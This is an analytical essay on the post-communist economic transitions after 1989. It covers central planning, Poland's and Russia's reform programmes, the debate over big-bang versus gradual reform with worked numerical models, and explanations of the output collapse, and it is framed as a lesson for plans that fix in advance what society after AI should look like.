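# What the post-communist transitions imply for plans that fix in advance what society after AI should look like

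## Planned economies in 1989 and the model reformers set out to copy

In the post-communist transition, about 28 countries, most of them in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, began from 1989 on to move away from central planning under a single ruling party and towards markets and, in many of them, democracy. Most of their leaders believed they already knew the goal, a society like those in Western Europe, and only had to reach it. The transition is therefore the largest recent case of leaders rebuilding whole societies towards an end state they took as known. Some people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform the economy now propose in advance what should follow, such as who should own the productive assets and how citizens should get an income. Such a proposal is a predefined target if people treat it as settled and think only implementation remains. The reformers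 of 1989 had a predefined target, and we can learn from their experience how well it served them.

### How a planned economy worked

In a planned economy, officials made the production decisions that firms in a market economy make by looking at prices and costs. A planning commission and the ministries set output targets for each enterprise, allocated the coal, steel and machines it needed, and fixed the price of what it sold. The state typically owned 90 percent or more of industrial production, according to Lipton and Sachs's *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe* (1990). (The two American economists were helping to dismantle this system as advisers to Solidarity, the Polish movement that took over the government in September 1989.) Money mattered little, because an enterprise automatically got the rubles to pay for any steel the plan entitled it to.

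Planners favoured heavy industry and very large enterprises. According to *Stabilization and Economic Reform in Russia* (Fischer 1992), 73 percent of Soviet industrial workers in 1988 worked in enterprises with a thousand employees or more, compared with 26 percent of American manufacturing workers. The Soviet Union made fifteen times as much steel per dollar of output as the United States, and it had 20 shops for every 10,000 people, compared with 135 in Japan.

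Almost no enterprise went bankrupt. Poland passed a bankruptcy law in 1983 but liquidated only 11 state firms in the years that followed. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this condition the soft budget constraint, in which a firm expects the state to cover its losses with cheap credit, subsidies or tax relief, and acts on that expectation. Managers gained standing from running bigger plants and lost almost nothing if an investment failed, so they asked for investment money without limit. Lipton and Sachs thought the chronic shortages came mainly from planners and central banks giving in to these requests, though they called this a hunch and doubted that anyone could measure it.

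When prices are fixed and people have more money to spend than there are goods to buy, they queue. Lipton and Sachs show the resulting loss in a small model. It has one good with a fixed price P and a fixed supply S, and total spending Y exceeds PS. Excess demand is ex = (Y − PS)/Y. People queue until the time spent waiting cancels the whole gain from buying at the official price, so welfare is U = S(1 − ex) + wN, where N is the time people have outside work and w is the value of an hour of it. If there are 100 units at a price of 1 and people have 125 to spend, excess demand is 20 percent, the black-market price is 1.25, and the queues waste time worth 20 of the 100 units. If the government then cuts spending to 100, measured real income falls by a fifth, but people are better off because they consume the same 100 units without queuing.

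This gave reformers a reason to discount a fall in measured wages. But the model holds S constant. If the policy that ends shortages also reduces production, each lost unit directly reduces welfare, and production fell in every transition country. Stanley Fischer, in a comment printed with Lipton and Sachs's paper, found their optimism puzzling and suspected that they were writing partly for a Polish public that was tiring of the programme.

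Trade within the bloc ran through the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, or Comecon, founded in 1949. *Russia and the Soviet Union Then and Now* (Fischer, 1994) recounts that Comecon did little in Stalin's lifetime because the Soviet government preferred to deal with its allies one at a time. Eastern European countries came to build large industries that processed Soviet raw materials and sent the goods back to the Soviet Union. Members traded at artificial prices and settled accounts in currencies that nobody could freely exchange, so a factory could sell its whole output for decades without finding out whether anyone else would have bought it.

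### Why it failed

The Soviet economy grew fast at first and then slowed. Western estimates put its growth at 6 percent a year in the 1950s, 5.2 percent in the 1960s, 3.7 percent in the 1970s and 2.0 percent in the early 1980s. The Soviet economist Khanin's estimate for the early 1980s is 0.6 percent. Fischer's simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union had grown by adding capital and workers, and could no longer get much growth from either. By 1980 some 87 percent of people of working age were in the labour force, against 71 percent in the United States, and each new machine added less output than the one before. Fischer did not think this fully explained the slowdown. Soviet industry was still far behind the best technology in use elsewhere, so it had plenty of room to catch up, but it had stopped doing so.

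The economist Dalibor Roháč, in *What Are the Lessons from Post-Communist Transitions?*, argues that the planners' task was too hard for two reasons. First, as Friedrich Hayek had argued, they needed knowledge that was scattered among people on the spot and that market prices would have summarized for them. Second, they depended on factory managers who benefited from overstating what they needed and understating what they could produce. Both arguments explain waste, but they do less to explain the slowdown, since planners were just as ignorant in the 1950s. Fischer lists more expensive energy, more complex production and weak incentives to innovate as likely contributors, and reports that the studies found no clear cause.

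The reformers of 1989 had seen firsthand how half-measures failed. Polish communists cut the share of inputs under central allocation from 70 percent in 1982 to about 10 percent in 1989, but they created no real competition and no owners with a reason to resist wage demands. Managers granted the demands, and the state financed them. In December 1989 Polish consumer prices were 636 percent higher than a year earlier. A 1987 Soviet law gave enterprises more freedom over output, but many asked to keep receiving state orders because they did not know where else they would get supplies. State orders still accounted for 90 percent of industrial production in 1988.

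### The destination

The new governments did not want a "third way" between plan and market. Politicians in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary dropped the idea within months, and the region's leaders described their aim as a "return to Europe". The radical reformers spoke of building normal societies. According to Sieroń's *Fast and Furious vs. Slow and Gentle* (2025), they meant democracies with market economies. Václav Klaus, the finance minister of Czechoslovakia and later Czech prime minister, recalled that they started from the need to "totally and unconditionally liquidate the communist political and economic system".

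The reformers' own papers show that the model they set out to copy was less exactly defined than the rhetoric suggested.

The reformers' target was a group of existing societies that people could visit. Lipton and Sachs noted in 1990 that Western Europe offered many economic models, and that the eastern countries had little reason yet to choose among them. They argued that these countries should first create what all the Western models shared: private ownership under a commercial law, a corporate structure for industry, and an independent financial system. An essay from the Hoover Institution recalls that Klaus, also in 1990, compared the transformation to chess, where a player must know the rules and the openings but cannot know what the board will look like after the 25th move.

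Agreement on adopting a market economy was limited. In *Roadblocks to Changing Economic Systems in Eastern Europe*, a paper first presented in September 1990, Marer (1992) counted four countries that seemed firmly committed to one (East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland) and four that were not, or not yet. Lipton and Sachs wrote that it was hard to find a national consensus on almost anything in the Soviet Union.

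### The four parts of the programme

Sachs and Lipton, in *Privatization in Eastern Europe*, named three fronts for reform, and most advisers added a fourth:

- Stabilization means ending high inflation by cutting deficits, subsidies and the creation of money.
- Liberalization means freeing prices, foreign trade and the founding of firms from state control. It includes a convertible currency, one that importers can buy freely at the official rate.
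- Privatization means moving state firms into private ownership.
- New institutions include commercial and bankruptcy law, a banking system, new taxes and a safety net for the unemployed.

The standard advice, in Fischer's summary, was to move as fast as possible on all fronts.

The Soviet Union produced the most literal blueprint, the Shatalin Plan of 1990, which aimed to create a market economy in 500 days, starting on 1 October. The first hundred days were for stabilization and for selling small businesses and housing. Price liberalization would begin only after that, and an upswing would start in the last hundred days. Gorbachev rejected the plan. Reading it in 1992, Fischer thought the idea of a sequence sensible but the timetable unrealistic, and observed that its drafters had not seen how close the Soviet Union was to collapse. The country dissolved in December 1991, before the 500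 days would have ended in February 1992.

### Poland, 1 January 1990

Lipton and Sachs promised a "sudden and comprehensive jump to a market economy" in their 1989 programme summary for Solidarity. Deputy prime minister Leszek Balcerowicz led the team that designed the actual measures, most of which took effect on a single day.

The government freed nearly all prices, keeping controls on about 5 percent of consumer goods and 5 percent of producer goods, chiefly utilities, transport and coal. It raised coal and electricity prices, which it still set, by 300 to 600 percent. It cut subsidies by about 8 percent of GDP, aiming to bring the budget deficit down from more than 8 percent of GDP to 1 percent. Parliament barred the central bank from lending to the government beyond small seasonal amounts, and the bank charged commercial banks monthly interest of 36 percent in January, 20 percent in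 February and 10 percent in March.

The government also devalued the currency from 6,500 to 9,500 zlotys to the dollar and let importers buy dollars at that single rate, which was backed by a $1 billion fund from Western governments. It abolished quotas on Western imports and set a uniform tariff of 20 percent, with few exceptions, to make foreign goods compete immediately with Poland's industrial giants. Wages were the only price it held down. State firms could raise their wage bills by 30 percent of the January rise in prices and 20 percent of later rises, and paid a tax of 200 percent or more on any increase above that.

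Prices in Poland rose 78 percent in January and about 5 percent in March, and the queues almost disappeared. The January package did not include privatization of large firms, which Lipton and Sachs expected to take many years. State manufacturing made up 30 percent of GDP and 85 percent of exports at the start, according to Brookings' *Taking Stock of Transition*. The best-known big bang was fast in stabilization and liberalization and slow in the other two parts.

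### Russia, January 1992

According to the Cato Institute's *What Went Wrong*, Yegor Gaidar, who ran economic policy under President Boris Yeltsin, tried to copy the Polish programme as precisely as possible. Russia started from a worse position than Poland. Lipton and Sachs, who had recently become advisers to the Russian government, reported in *Prospects for Russia's Economic Reforms* (1992) that the 1991 deficit was about 20 percent of GNP and that the foreign currency reserves would have paid for a few hours of imports.

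At the beginning of January the government freed most prices. It kept control of energy prices and, for some months, the prices of milk and a few other goods. Oil still sold that summer at 10 to 20 percent of the world price. A decree of 29 January permitted all economic activity that the law did not expressly forbid, which reversed the Soviet rule. The government cut subsidies, arms purchases and investment in enterprises, and introduced a value added tax of 28 percent. It let the ruble float in twice-weekly auctions but kept several exchange rates until July. It also kept quotas and taxes on exports of energy and raw materials. Sales of small state businesses began that year, with a voucher scheme for large ones to follow.

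Gaidar had expected prices to rise two and a half or three times over. Lipton and Sachs put the rise in January alone at 250 percent, with many goods up tenfold or more. Russia departed further from Poland's example in its credit policy. Its central bank raised its annual lending rate from 6 to 20 percent in a month when prices more than tripled. Over the next six months, it lent commercial banks about as much as the total stock of cash and bank reserves at the start of the year. The central banks of fourteen other new states could also create ruble credit. Inflation for 1992 reached 2,500 percent.

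Fischer noted that Russia had reversed the usual order by freeing prices before it controlled the budget and credit. He thought the choice defensible because so much trade had already moved to black markets. The measures themselves support the claim that Russia's programme was much less complete than Poland's, though advisers have an interest in blaming a poor result on incomplete execution. Critics call a big bang "shock therapy", and the term covers both programmes.

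### Pace and destination

Supporters of the big bang, who wanted to carry out most reforms at once, then argued for years with gradualists, who wanted them in sequence or over a longer period. According to Sieroń, the gradualists agreed with their opponents about the direction of reform but wanted a slower pace. The camps also overlapped on specific policies. Kornai backed all the basic principles of the Lipton and Sachs programme but held that nobody could privatize in a big bang. Fischer wanted Russia to stabilize rapidly but take up to a decade to sell its largest firms.

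A minority disputed the model to be copied. Kornai complained in 1990 that market socialism, which combines public ownership with markets, was being revived by people who were not communists. The American Prospect's *Beyond Shock Therapy* (1993) argued that the more interventionist economies of Western Europe and Asia had grown faster than Britain and the United States, and that eastern Europe would need some form of planning to avoid collapse. Even there, the practical question was how to get through the interim. Some gradualists, Peter Murrell among them, went further and saw transition as an evolutionary process in which societies would discover the norms that markets need, which implies that nobody could write them all down beforehand.

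Most of the debate, though, is about whether fast reformers recovered sooner than slow ones, which is a question of pace. Both groups were moving toward the same model, so comparing their speeds cannot show whether it was wise to fix that model in advance.

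## The case for reforming at once and the case for reforming in steps

Iwasaki and Suzuki's *Radicalism versus Gradualism* (2014) sorted 137 studies by their position on the pace of reform. It found that supporters of rapid reform wanted much the same thing, while some gradualists wanted a slower pace, some wanted a particular order, and others took an eclectic line. Only 46 of the studies used statistics to support their case and only 23 used a mathematical model, so at least about half relied on verbal argument alone. Over three quarters of the studies' authors worked in North America or Western Europe.

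### Why all at once

Lipton and Sachs called the transition "a seamless web" because they thought each reform depended on the others. A government cannot restructure industry until prices show which firms make something worth more than it costs. Prices cannot show this while people have more money than there are goods to buy, so the government must also cut spending and credit and make the currency convertible. And it cannot keep credit tight for long while prices are still arbitrary, because it has no sensible basis for deciding which firms should close.

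Poland had already tried partial reform. In its last years, the communist government let people start private firms but kept fixing the prices at which state factories sold. Private firms could often get inputs only on the black market, while many sold their goods to state buyers at official prices, which squeezed their profits. Some state managers opened their own private firms, sold them the factory's output at the official price, and resold it for much more.

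Even Lipton and Sachs allowed for a delay in selling the large state firms. Until the firms were sold, they proposed keeping them on "a tight leash", with wage controls and curbs on investment. Gradualists relied on the same idea, that a government can sometimes use a stopgap where a reform is missing.

The political case for speed was that painful reforms are easier to pass early. Balcerowicz held that a great upheaval is followed by a short period of "extraordinary politics". As Sieroń recounts it, people then think more about the common good and accept economic changes they would normally resist. Later, ordinary politics returns, and groups go back to pursuing their own interests. Lipton and Sachs reached a similar view from Latin America in the 1980s, where politicians who promised painless solutions had done well in fragile new democracies in deep economic crisis. They also expected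 proportional representation to produce weak coalitions, as it had in Poland between 1920 and 1926. They advised governments to take the painful measures at the start of their term.

Events in Poland partly fit the window argument, since consent seemed to run out quickly. According to *Transition*, a set of university lecture slides by Grigoriadis, Tadeusz Mazowiecki's Solidarity-led government did not survive the 1990 election campaign, and governments were unstable until 1993. The left-wing coalition that followed slowed privatization, and the economy grew well under it. Voters can turn against a reform because politicians misled them or because the reform hurt them. Under the window argument, both are obstacles to get past, but a gradualist would want to know which one happened in Poland.

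A reform also works better if people expect it to last. A manager who thinks the subsidies will come back has little reason to cut costs. Roháč (2013), in *Go Big or Go Home*, describes governments that announce a modest reform under economic pressure, reverse it, and try again when things get worse, until nobody believes even a sincere reformer. He contrasts them with Czechoslovakia, which freed 95 percent of consumer prices in early 1991 and never controlled them again. However, Lipton and Sachs noted that Czechoslovakia's markets for basic goods had mostly cleared even under communism, so freeing prices was probably less of a shock there than in Poland.

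The case for reforming at once is strongest for prices. If a government raises controlled prices in stages, anyone who can store goods has a reason to hold them back until the next rise. *Should price reform proceed gradually or in a "big bang?"* uses this hoarding to help explain why shortages often seem to get worse after the first price increases even though output rises. Voters see the shortages and decide that the reform has failed, which may bring down a reformist government. This argument applies only when people can store the goods and foresee the price rise, so it gives no reason to hurry a bankruptcy law.

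Reformers also wanted to move before their opponents could organize. Klaus, quoted by Sieroń, recalled that the Czechoslovak reformers did not want to give them "time to organize and block change". Lipton and Sachs thought the greatest political risk, apart from a disaster in the Soviet Union, was that workers, managers and officials in declining industries would combine to stop the adjustment, as in Argentina. A staged programme gives such groups warning. It also needs capable officials to manage it, and Lipton and Sachs did not trust people who had spent their careers in central planning to run anything subtle.

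Supporters of rapid reform hoped that people would see a big bang as irreversible and change their behaviour accordingly. Galiani, Torre and Torrens conclude from a model of reform and counter-reform that deliberately making a reform harder to undo is risky, because it may be reversed anyway, and the reversal may do more harm than the reform did good.

Foreign creditors gave Poland a separate reason to hurry. Western governments held two thirds of its debt, and Balcerowicz judged that they would forgive some of this debt only in return for a comprehensive and radical programme. This was a good reason for Poland to move fast, but it depended on the creditors' beliefs about speed, which might have been wrong.

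### Why in steps

The gradualist case starts from how little anyone knew. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, recalls that economists had no theory of transition when the Berlin Wall fell, and that they failed to predict the huge fall in output after governments freed prices. In his account, supporters of speed took the gains as certain, since capitalism had clearly done better in the West and eastern countries could copy it. Gradualists thought that a whole country could end up anywhere between the West German economic miracle and the Weimar Republic. Roland admits that this contrast is schematic, and that he compares the radicals of 1990 with gradualists who had had ten more years to learn.

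Sachs did not think Poland was gambling, and told Feffer in *Returning Poland to Europe* that it would be like the rest of Europe and not "some new hybrid or new experiment". Against this view, Roland argues that we can know which economies succeeded without knowing which combination of ingredients made them succeed, or how hard those ingredients are to reproduce in another country.

In the IMF magazine Finance & Development (2004), the economist John McMillan agreed with the radicals that reforms depend on one another. He cited a study of 24 countries that had opened their trade substantially. About half of them then grew faster, a quarter saw no change, and a quarter grew more slowly. McMillan thought the countries that did not grow faster lacked some other reform that trade opening needs, such as one that lets workers move to growing industries. He granted that this seems to be a reason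 to do everything at once.

McMillan doubted that experts could foresee the right package of reforms, because nobody can predict how the pieces will fit together: "If we could plan the reforms, we could have planned the economy." He also objected that some pieces take a long time to build. A stock market needs accountants with reputations to lose, judges who understand fraud, a regulator and a business press. A government can free prices in a day, but it has to develop these gradually.

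McMillan took his framework from the philosopher Karl Popper, who in 1945 contrasted utopian social engineering, which works from a blueprint for the whole society, with piecemeal engineering, which attacks the most urgent evils one at a time. McMillan classed the big bang as utopian because it was comprehensive and because Sachs had named its endpoint, "normal" capitalism. Most gradualists objected only to its comprehensiveness. McMillan himself wrote that "we may know where we should be headed", but he thought reformers did not know how to get there.

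Oleh Havrylyshyn replied to him in the same issue. He conceded that some countries had privatized too fast and that this had left them with weak institutions and owners who captured the state. But he counted eight of nine rapid reformers as clear successes.

Gradualists had a political argument too. Roland holds that a government should begin with the reforms most likely to turn out well, because voters who have gained from the first reform will accept a less popular second one to keep those gains. If it begins with the most painful reform, it risks a backlash that ends the programme. The radicals answered that partial reform creates groups who profit from it and then block further reform.

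Roland finds a contradiction in that answer. If reforms depend on one another so strongly that a partial reform cannot last, then a partial reform cannot stall the process for long either, because the country must either complete the reforms or reverse them. This argument works if voters make the decision, but less well if a few people profit from the half-reformed economy and have the power to keep it that way, like the Polish managers who resold their own factories' output.

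### A model of the choice

Mathias Dewatripont and Roland put these arguments into a formal model in 1995. In an earlier model, by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991), people know how many will win and lose from a reform but not who. Suppose that 60 percent of voters would gain 10 each and 40 percent would lose 20 each. Every voter's expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so they all vote against a reform that most of them would want to keep afterwards. Grigoriadis shows that in this setting reforming in steps does at best as well as a big bang. Voters already know the totals, so they learn nothing from a first step about whether the package is good for the country.

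Reforming in steps can be better than reforming at once only if people are unsure how the whole country will fare. Dewatripont and Roland assume two reforms that depend on each other. Under a big bang, the country introduces both, sees the result, and either keeps them or pays to undo them. Under gradualism, it introduces the first and learns something about how the full package would turn out. Then it either adds the second or pays to undo the first. Keeping only the first reform is so bad that nobody would choose it.

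Let B be the expected value of the big bang and G that of going in steps. The difference, as Grigoriadis sets it out, comes to

G − B = (1 − δ)E[P] − (1 − δ)B + δπ(−ξ − V).

Here δ is the weight people put on everything after the first period. P is the payoff while only the first reform is in place, and E[P] is its average, which is negative. The first term is therefore the loss from the half-reformed period. The second is the loss from receiving the benefits of full reform one period late.

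The last term is the gain from being able to turn back early. π is the probability that people learn something bad enough from the first reform to turn back, ξ is the cost of undoing that reform, and V is what they could expect if they continued anyway. They turn back only when V is worse than −ξ, so this term is never negative. If people learn nothing from the first reform, π is zero, and reforming in steps is worse than reforming at once whenever the full package is worth having.

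### The choice in numbers

The following figures are invented for illustration. Full reform is equally likely to be worth +100 or −60, and undoing it brings a loss of 40. In the bad case the country undoes the reform, since losing 40 is better than losing 60, so reforming at once has an expected value of (100 − 40)/2 = 30.

Now suppose the country can take a first step that shows which case holds. In the good case it continues and gets 100, and in the bad case it undoes the step and loses 10. Either way, it loses c from the delay and the half-reformed period. Reforming in steps is then worth (100 − 10)/2 − c = 45 − c, which beats the big bang if c is below 15. The table changes one assumption at a time.

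| Assumption | Big bang | Steps | Steps win if |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 45 − c | c is below 15 |
| The first step reveals nothing | 30 | 30 − c | never |
| Full reform costs only 10 to undo | 45 | 45 − c | never |
| Full reform costs 60 or more to undo | 20 | 45 − c | c is below 25 |
| The first step gives the right answer nine times in ten | 30 | 38 − c | c is below 8 |

Three quantities decide the result: the cost of reversal, what a partial step teaches, and the cost of delay.

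The advantage of reforming in steps comes from the first step costing less to undo than the whole reform. If the whole reform costs little to undo, a country might as well try it all at once. If undoing it costs 60 or more, nobody will ever do so, and the value of the big bang falls to 20. So the irreversibility that some reformers wanted makes their own strategy worth less in this example.

The reformers answered that a high reversal cost also protects a good reform from its opponents. To add this to the example, suppose that in the good case there is a probability s that opponents use the interval between steps to force a retreat, so that the country loses 10 instead of gaining 100. Steps are then worth 45 − 55s − c. If c is 5, they are worth less than the big bang once s exceeds about 18 percent. Balcerowicz's window and Klaus's worry about opponents both amount to claims that s is large,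 but nobody in 1990 had a way to measure it.

**Learning from a partial step.** A partial step still helps if its result correctly predicts the outcome of full reform nine times in ten, but it justifies much less delay than a step that is always right. If the result is right less than about 79 percent of the time, the step has no value as a test, because the country would do better to continue even after a bad result. The more reforms depend on one another (the "seamless web"), the less a country can learn from trying one alone. The private firms that failed in late communist Poland could not buy inputs at reasonable prices, so their failure was little evidence of how private firms would do in a market economy.

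With inflation as high as Poland's, delaying stabilization would have done great damage. Delaying the sale of a large steelworks was probably much less harmful, and a bad sale is hard to reverse. A government can therefore have good reason to move fast on one reform and slowly on another, roughly as Lipton and Sachs proposed.

Voters may also accept a reform in steps that they would refuse as a package. If the good outcome were worth only 30, the big bang would be worth (30 − 40)/2 = −5 and voters would reject it. Steps would be worth 10 − c, and voters would accept them if c were below 10.

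In all these cases the country ends up either with full reform or back where it started. Neither the model nor the example includes a better destination that the country could discover on the way. Suppose there is a third arrangement, worth 20, which the country can adopt after turning back. In the bad case, a country going in steps now gets 20 − 10 = 10, and one that chose the big bang gets 20 − 40 = −20. Steps are now worth 55 − c and the big bang is worth 40. Both are worth 10 more than before, so steps are still better only if c is below 15. In this example, being willing to change the destination adds the same value at either speed, as long as the country can still turn back.

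## Why output collapsed

The examples above treat the loss during the half-reformed period as known, but in 1990 nobody knew how large it would be. Theory gave some reason to expect a gain, because planned economies wasted so much that ending the waste should have raised output (Blanchard and Kremer 1997, *Disorganization*). Instead, output across 28 countries fell, on average, to 60 percent of its level at the end of socialism (Iwasaki and Kumo 2016, *Decline and Growth in Transition Economies*).

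| Country | Base year | Fall in GDP to lowest point | Years of decline | Back at base-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1989 | 18% | 2 | about 1996 |
| Czechia | 1989 | 13% | 3 | about 2000 |
| Hungary | 1989 | 18% | 4 | about 2000 |
| Estonia | 1991 | 23% | 3 | about 1998 |
| Russia | 1991 | 37% | 5 | about 2006 |
| Ukraine | 1991 | 55% | 8 | not by 2015 |
| Uzbekistan | 1991 | 18% | 4 | about 2000 |

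The size and length of each fall in output come from Iwasaki and Kumo. The recovery dates, except Ukraine's, are estimates based on each country's average growth in the ten years after its low point, and could be off by a year or two.

The two groups of countries are not quite comparable, because output in the Soviet republics was already falling before 1991. Popov's *Shock Therapy Versus Gradualism* measured output in the three Baltic states from its peak and found falls of 36 to 60 percent, so Estonia's 23 percent is much too low as a peak-to-trough figure.

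### Broken supply chains

Blanchard and Kremer called their explanation disorganization. Under central planning, a factory often had, or knew of, only one supplier for an important input and only one buyer for its product. The planners made the supplier deliver. When the planners lost that power, each pair of firms had to strike its own bargain, and many failed to.

A few failed deliveries can stop a lot of production. Suppose a product needs all its parts, and each supplier delivers 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. A factory with 10 suppliers can complete the product 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one with 20 suppliers only 36 percent. If suppliers delivered 99 percent of the time, the figures would be 90 and 82 percent. In an established market economy the factory would usually find another supplier, but in 1992 there often wasn't one.

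One reason suppliers refused to deliver, even when the finished product was worth more than any other use of their inputs, is that firms could not rely on contracts. Suppose a product passes along a row of firms and is worth 1 when finished and nothing before that. Each firm must make its part first and negotiate the price after it has spent the money, when nobody else wants the part. If the buyer and seller split the gain equally at each sale, the second-to-last firm gets 1/2, the firm before it gets 1/4, and with four such sales the first firm gets 1/16. It cannot pay the supplier of the raw material more than that. A supplier who can earn 0.07 elsewhere will therefore leave, and the country gives up a product worth 1 for one worth 0.07. If the firms could sign enforceable contracts before starting work, production would go ahead.

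Bargains can also fail because the buyer does not know what the supplier could earn elsewhere. For example, a factory might need four inputs and make goods worth 4 if it gets all of them, and nothing otherwise. Each supplier has another use for its input, worth between 0 and 1, and only the supplier knows the exact value. Production is always worthwhile, but the factory makes no profit if it pays 1 for each input, so it offers a lower price p and risks a refusal. Its expected profit is p⁴ × 4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. Each supplier accepts that price with probability 0.8, so the factory gets all four inputs only 41 percent of the time. Even counting what the suppliers earn elsewhere when the deal fails, average output is about three quarters of what it could have been. With more suppliers, the loss grows to almost a third.

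In this example, output starts to fall because private opportunities improve. Before the transition, suppliers had no better use for their inputs and accepted a low price. Total output returns to its old level only when the best outside opportunities are worth about twice what the input is worth in the factory.

Key workers could leave for similar reasons, and a firm can fail mainly because its staff expect it to. Blanchard and Kremer consider engineers who must decide whether to stay before they know what their colleagues will do. If one leaves, output per worker drops to a fifth of its full level. When the best outside job pays 1 percent more than the firm would pay if everyone stayed, expected output per worker is 92 percent of the full level in a firm with two such engineers and 21 percent in a firm with three.

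Western firms face these problems too, but they have contracts, reputations, other suppliers and cash. A firm with enough cash can pay on delivery and guarantee wages. Most state firms in transition had little cash, and courts could seize little from a firm close to bankruptcy. Suppliers who expected a customer to disappear also had less reason to treat it well. Blanchard and Kremer think this began before the reforms, as Soviet firms came to expect change in the mid-1980s and took the plan less seriously.

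### Evidence for disorganization

If this account is right, output should have fallen most for products with the most complex mix of inputs. Blanchard and Kremer tested this on 159 goods in nine countries, seven of them former Soviet republics, mostly from 1992 to 1994. They measured complexity as 1 minus the sum of the squared input shares, so a good made from a single input scores 0 and one that uses many inputs equally scores close to 1. Medical equipment scored 0.94, bread 0.34 and cotton products 0.19.

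Output of these goods fell by 46 percent on average, and by more for complex goods. A good one standard deviation more complex than another lost about 3 percentage points more output, or 5 to 8 points without adjusting for the fact that durable goods do worse in any recession. This difference is small compared with the average fall. The measure of complexity is crude, since it ranks logging above railway equipment, and random errors of that kind would make a true effect look smaller. The test also compares goods with one another, so it cannot show how much of the fall they all shared came from disorganization.

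Surveys of firms help show where broken supply links mattered. In Russia, 82 percent of industrial firms reported shortages of materials in 1991, the last year of controlled prices. The share fell to 46 percent in 1992 and about 20 percent from 1993 to 1995. In Kyrgyzstan, 57 percent of food processors named shortages as their main problem in 1993. Kyrgyz industries that used more foreign materials did not report more shortages, so links broke within the country as well as across the new borders.

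In Poland, however, missing inputs cannot explain most of the slump. The share of firms short of supplies or workers fell from 62 percent in October 1989 to 37 percent in January 1990, when the big bang began, and to 10 percent by April, but output kept falling until 1991.

Later work on the former Soviet Union mostly supports Blanchard and Kremer. *Extending the economics of disorganization* repeated their test for Ukraine and Kazakhstan and again found that output fell more for goods with longer and more complex domestic supply chains. Konings and Walsh, in *Disorganization in the Transition Process*, studied 300 Ukrainian firms and found that disorganization held back employment and productivity growth in firms that had existed under planning.

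In *Transition and the output fall*, Roland and Verdier (1999) reach a similar result without any failed bargains. In their model, freed firms look for better long-term partners and invest only after finding them. During the search, old links break, investment falls and machines wear out without replacement. They conclude that a government may avoid the fall by keeping plan quotas in force while freeing whatever firms produce above them, as China did. Here the fall does depend on how a government frees the economy, because a fast liberalization sends all firms looking for new partners at the same time.

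### Credit and prices

Calvo and Coricelli (1993), in *Output Collapse in Eastern Europe*, proposed a shortage of bank credit as a cause. After the stabilization programmes, bank lending, adjusted for inflation, fell sharply in every eastern European country they examined except Hungary. A firm that cannot borrow cannot buy materials before it sells its goods, so it cuts production even if it has customers. They tested this explanation on 85 branches of Polish industry and concluded only that they could not rule it out. Hungary's output fell about as much as Poland's, which suggests that a credit squeeze was not necessary for a slump of that size.

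In Russia the share of firms that blamed a lack of money for limiting production rose from 18 percent in 1991 to over 60 percent from 1993 on. But a firm with no customers also runs out of money, so part of the increase was probably an effect of the slump. Firms got around the shortage by bartering. In *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, Marin and Schnitzer studied 165 barter deals in Ukraine in 1997 and argue that the goods work like a hostage, giving each side some security when lenders cannot enforce repayment.

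The credit squeeze was the mechanism most directly under the government's control. Poland's central bank could have set lower interest rates in January 1990, but it was trying to stop very high inflation, which also destroys the value of firms' cash and credit. A slower stabilization could have been easier on borrowers in the first months and worse for them later.

Freeing prices hurt firms in a different way. Planners had kept energy and many materials cheap, and whole industries existed because of it. Once prices rose, some factories could not cover their costs. The best evidence is in Blanchard and Kremer's own regressions. In sectors where input costs grew one standard deviation faster between 1990 and 1992, output fell about 10 percentage points more, a larger difference than they found for complexity. The gap between a sector's domestic prices and world prices before the reforms, which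 should also matter, had no clear effect.

Popov attributes the whole slump to moving people and capital out of industries that planning had made too large, including arms production. Factories could shrink quickly, but new firms grew slowly because banks were weak, property rights uncertain and housing hard to find for workers who moved. He traces more than 60 percent of the differences between countries to their starting conditions.

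On this view a country had to restructure eventually, but it could choose how quickly to expose the old industries to new prices. Raising prices slowly gives new firms time to grow before the old ones close, while taxpayers pay to keep the old ones running. But freeing only some buyers from price controls can cause shortages, as Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in a 1992 model. If private firms may pay any price and state firms may not, suppliers sell to the private firms and the state factories run short, even where they would have made better use of the inputs. Blanchard and Kremer accept that this happened in Russia, but add that firms still reported shortages years after nearly all prices were free, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

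### The end of Soviet trade, and Finland

Comecon dissolved in 1991, and its members lost the customers they had built their factories to serve. To isolate the effect of that loss, economists studied Finland, which had close trade ties to the Soviet Union but already had markets, private owners and working courts. Finland's GDP fell by 11 percent between 1990 and 1993, and its unemployment rate rose from 3.5 to 16.5 percent.

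*The Finnish Great Depression* (Gorodnichenko, Mendoza and Tesar, 2012) describes how Finland swapped manufactured goods for Soviet oil and gas under five-year agreements. About 20 percent of Finland's exports went to the Soviet Union, including 85 percent of its shipbuilding exports. Finnish firms made many of these goods to Soviet specifications and could not easily sell them elsewhere. They also charged the Soviet Union at least 10 percent more than Western buyers paid, which in effect made Finland's oil cheaper. The Soviet Union cancelled the arrangement in December 1990. According to VoxEU's *Large trade shocks and economic crises*, Finnish exports to the Soviet Union fell by 67 percent in the next two quarters.

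Gorodnichenko and colleagues built a model of the Finnish economy from data for the years before the collapse, then removed the Soviet export market and raised the oil price by 10 percent. Output in the model fell 17 percent below its trend, compared with 21 percent in reality. Most of the model's fall came from the lost market, since the higher oil price alone lowered output by less than 3 percent. When wages in the model could fall freely, the slump was only 8 percent, because firms cut pay instead of jobs and workers kept spending on local services. The model also recovered too quickly, with output 9 percent below trend after seven years, when Finland's was still 17 percent below.

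Sweden provides a rough check on the model's estimate. It had a banking and currency crisis at about the same time and similar labour markets, but it did hardly any trade with the Soviet Union. Its output fell 8 percent below trend, and the 13-point gap between the two countries is close to the estimate.

Gulan, Haavio and Kilponen (2021), in *Can large trade shocks cause crises?*, dispute the size of the effect. They find that the loss of Soviet trade did significant damage but could not have caused a full crisis without shocks from inside Finland. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Can large trade shocks cause crises?* gives the financial crisis the central role and also cites a long fall in world paper prices. The comparison with Sweden does not settle the disagreement, because two countries can have banking crises of very different severity.

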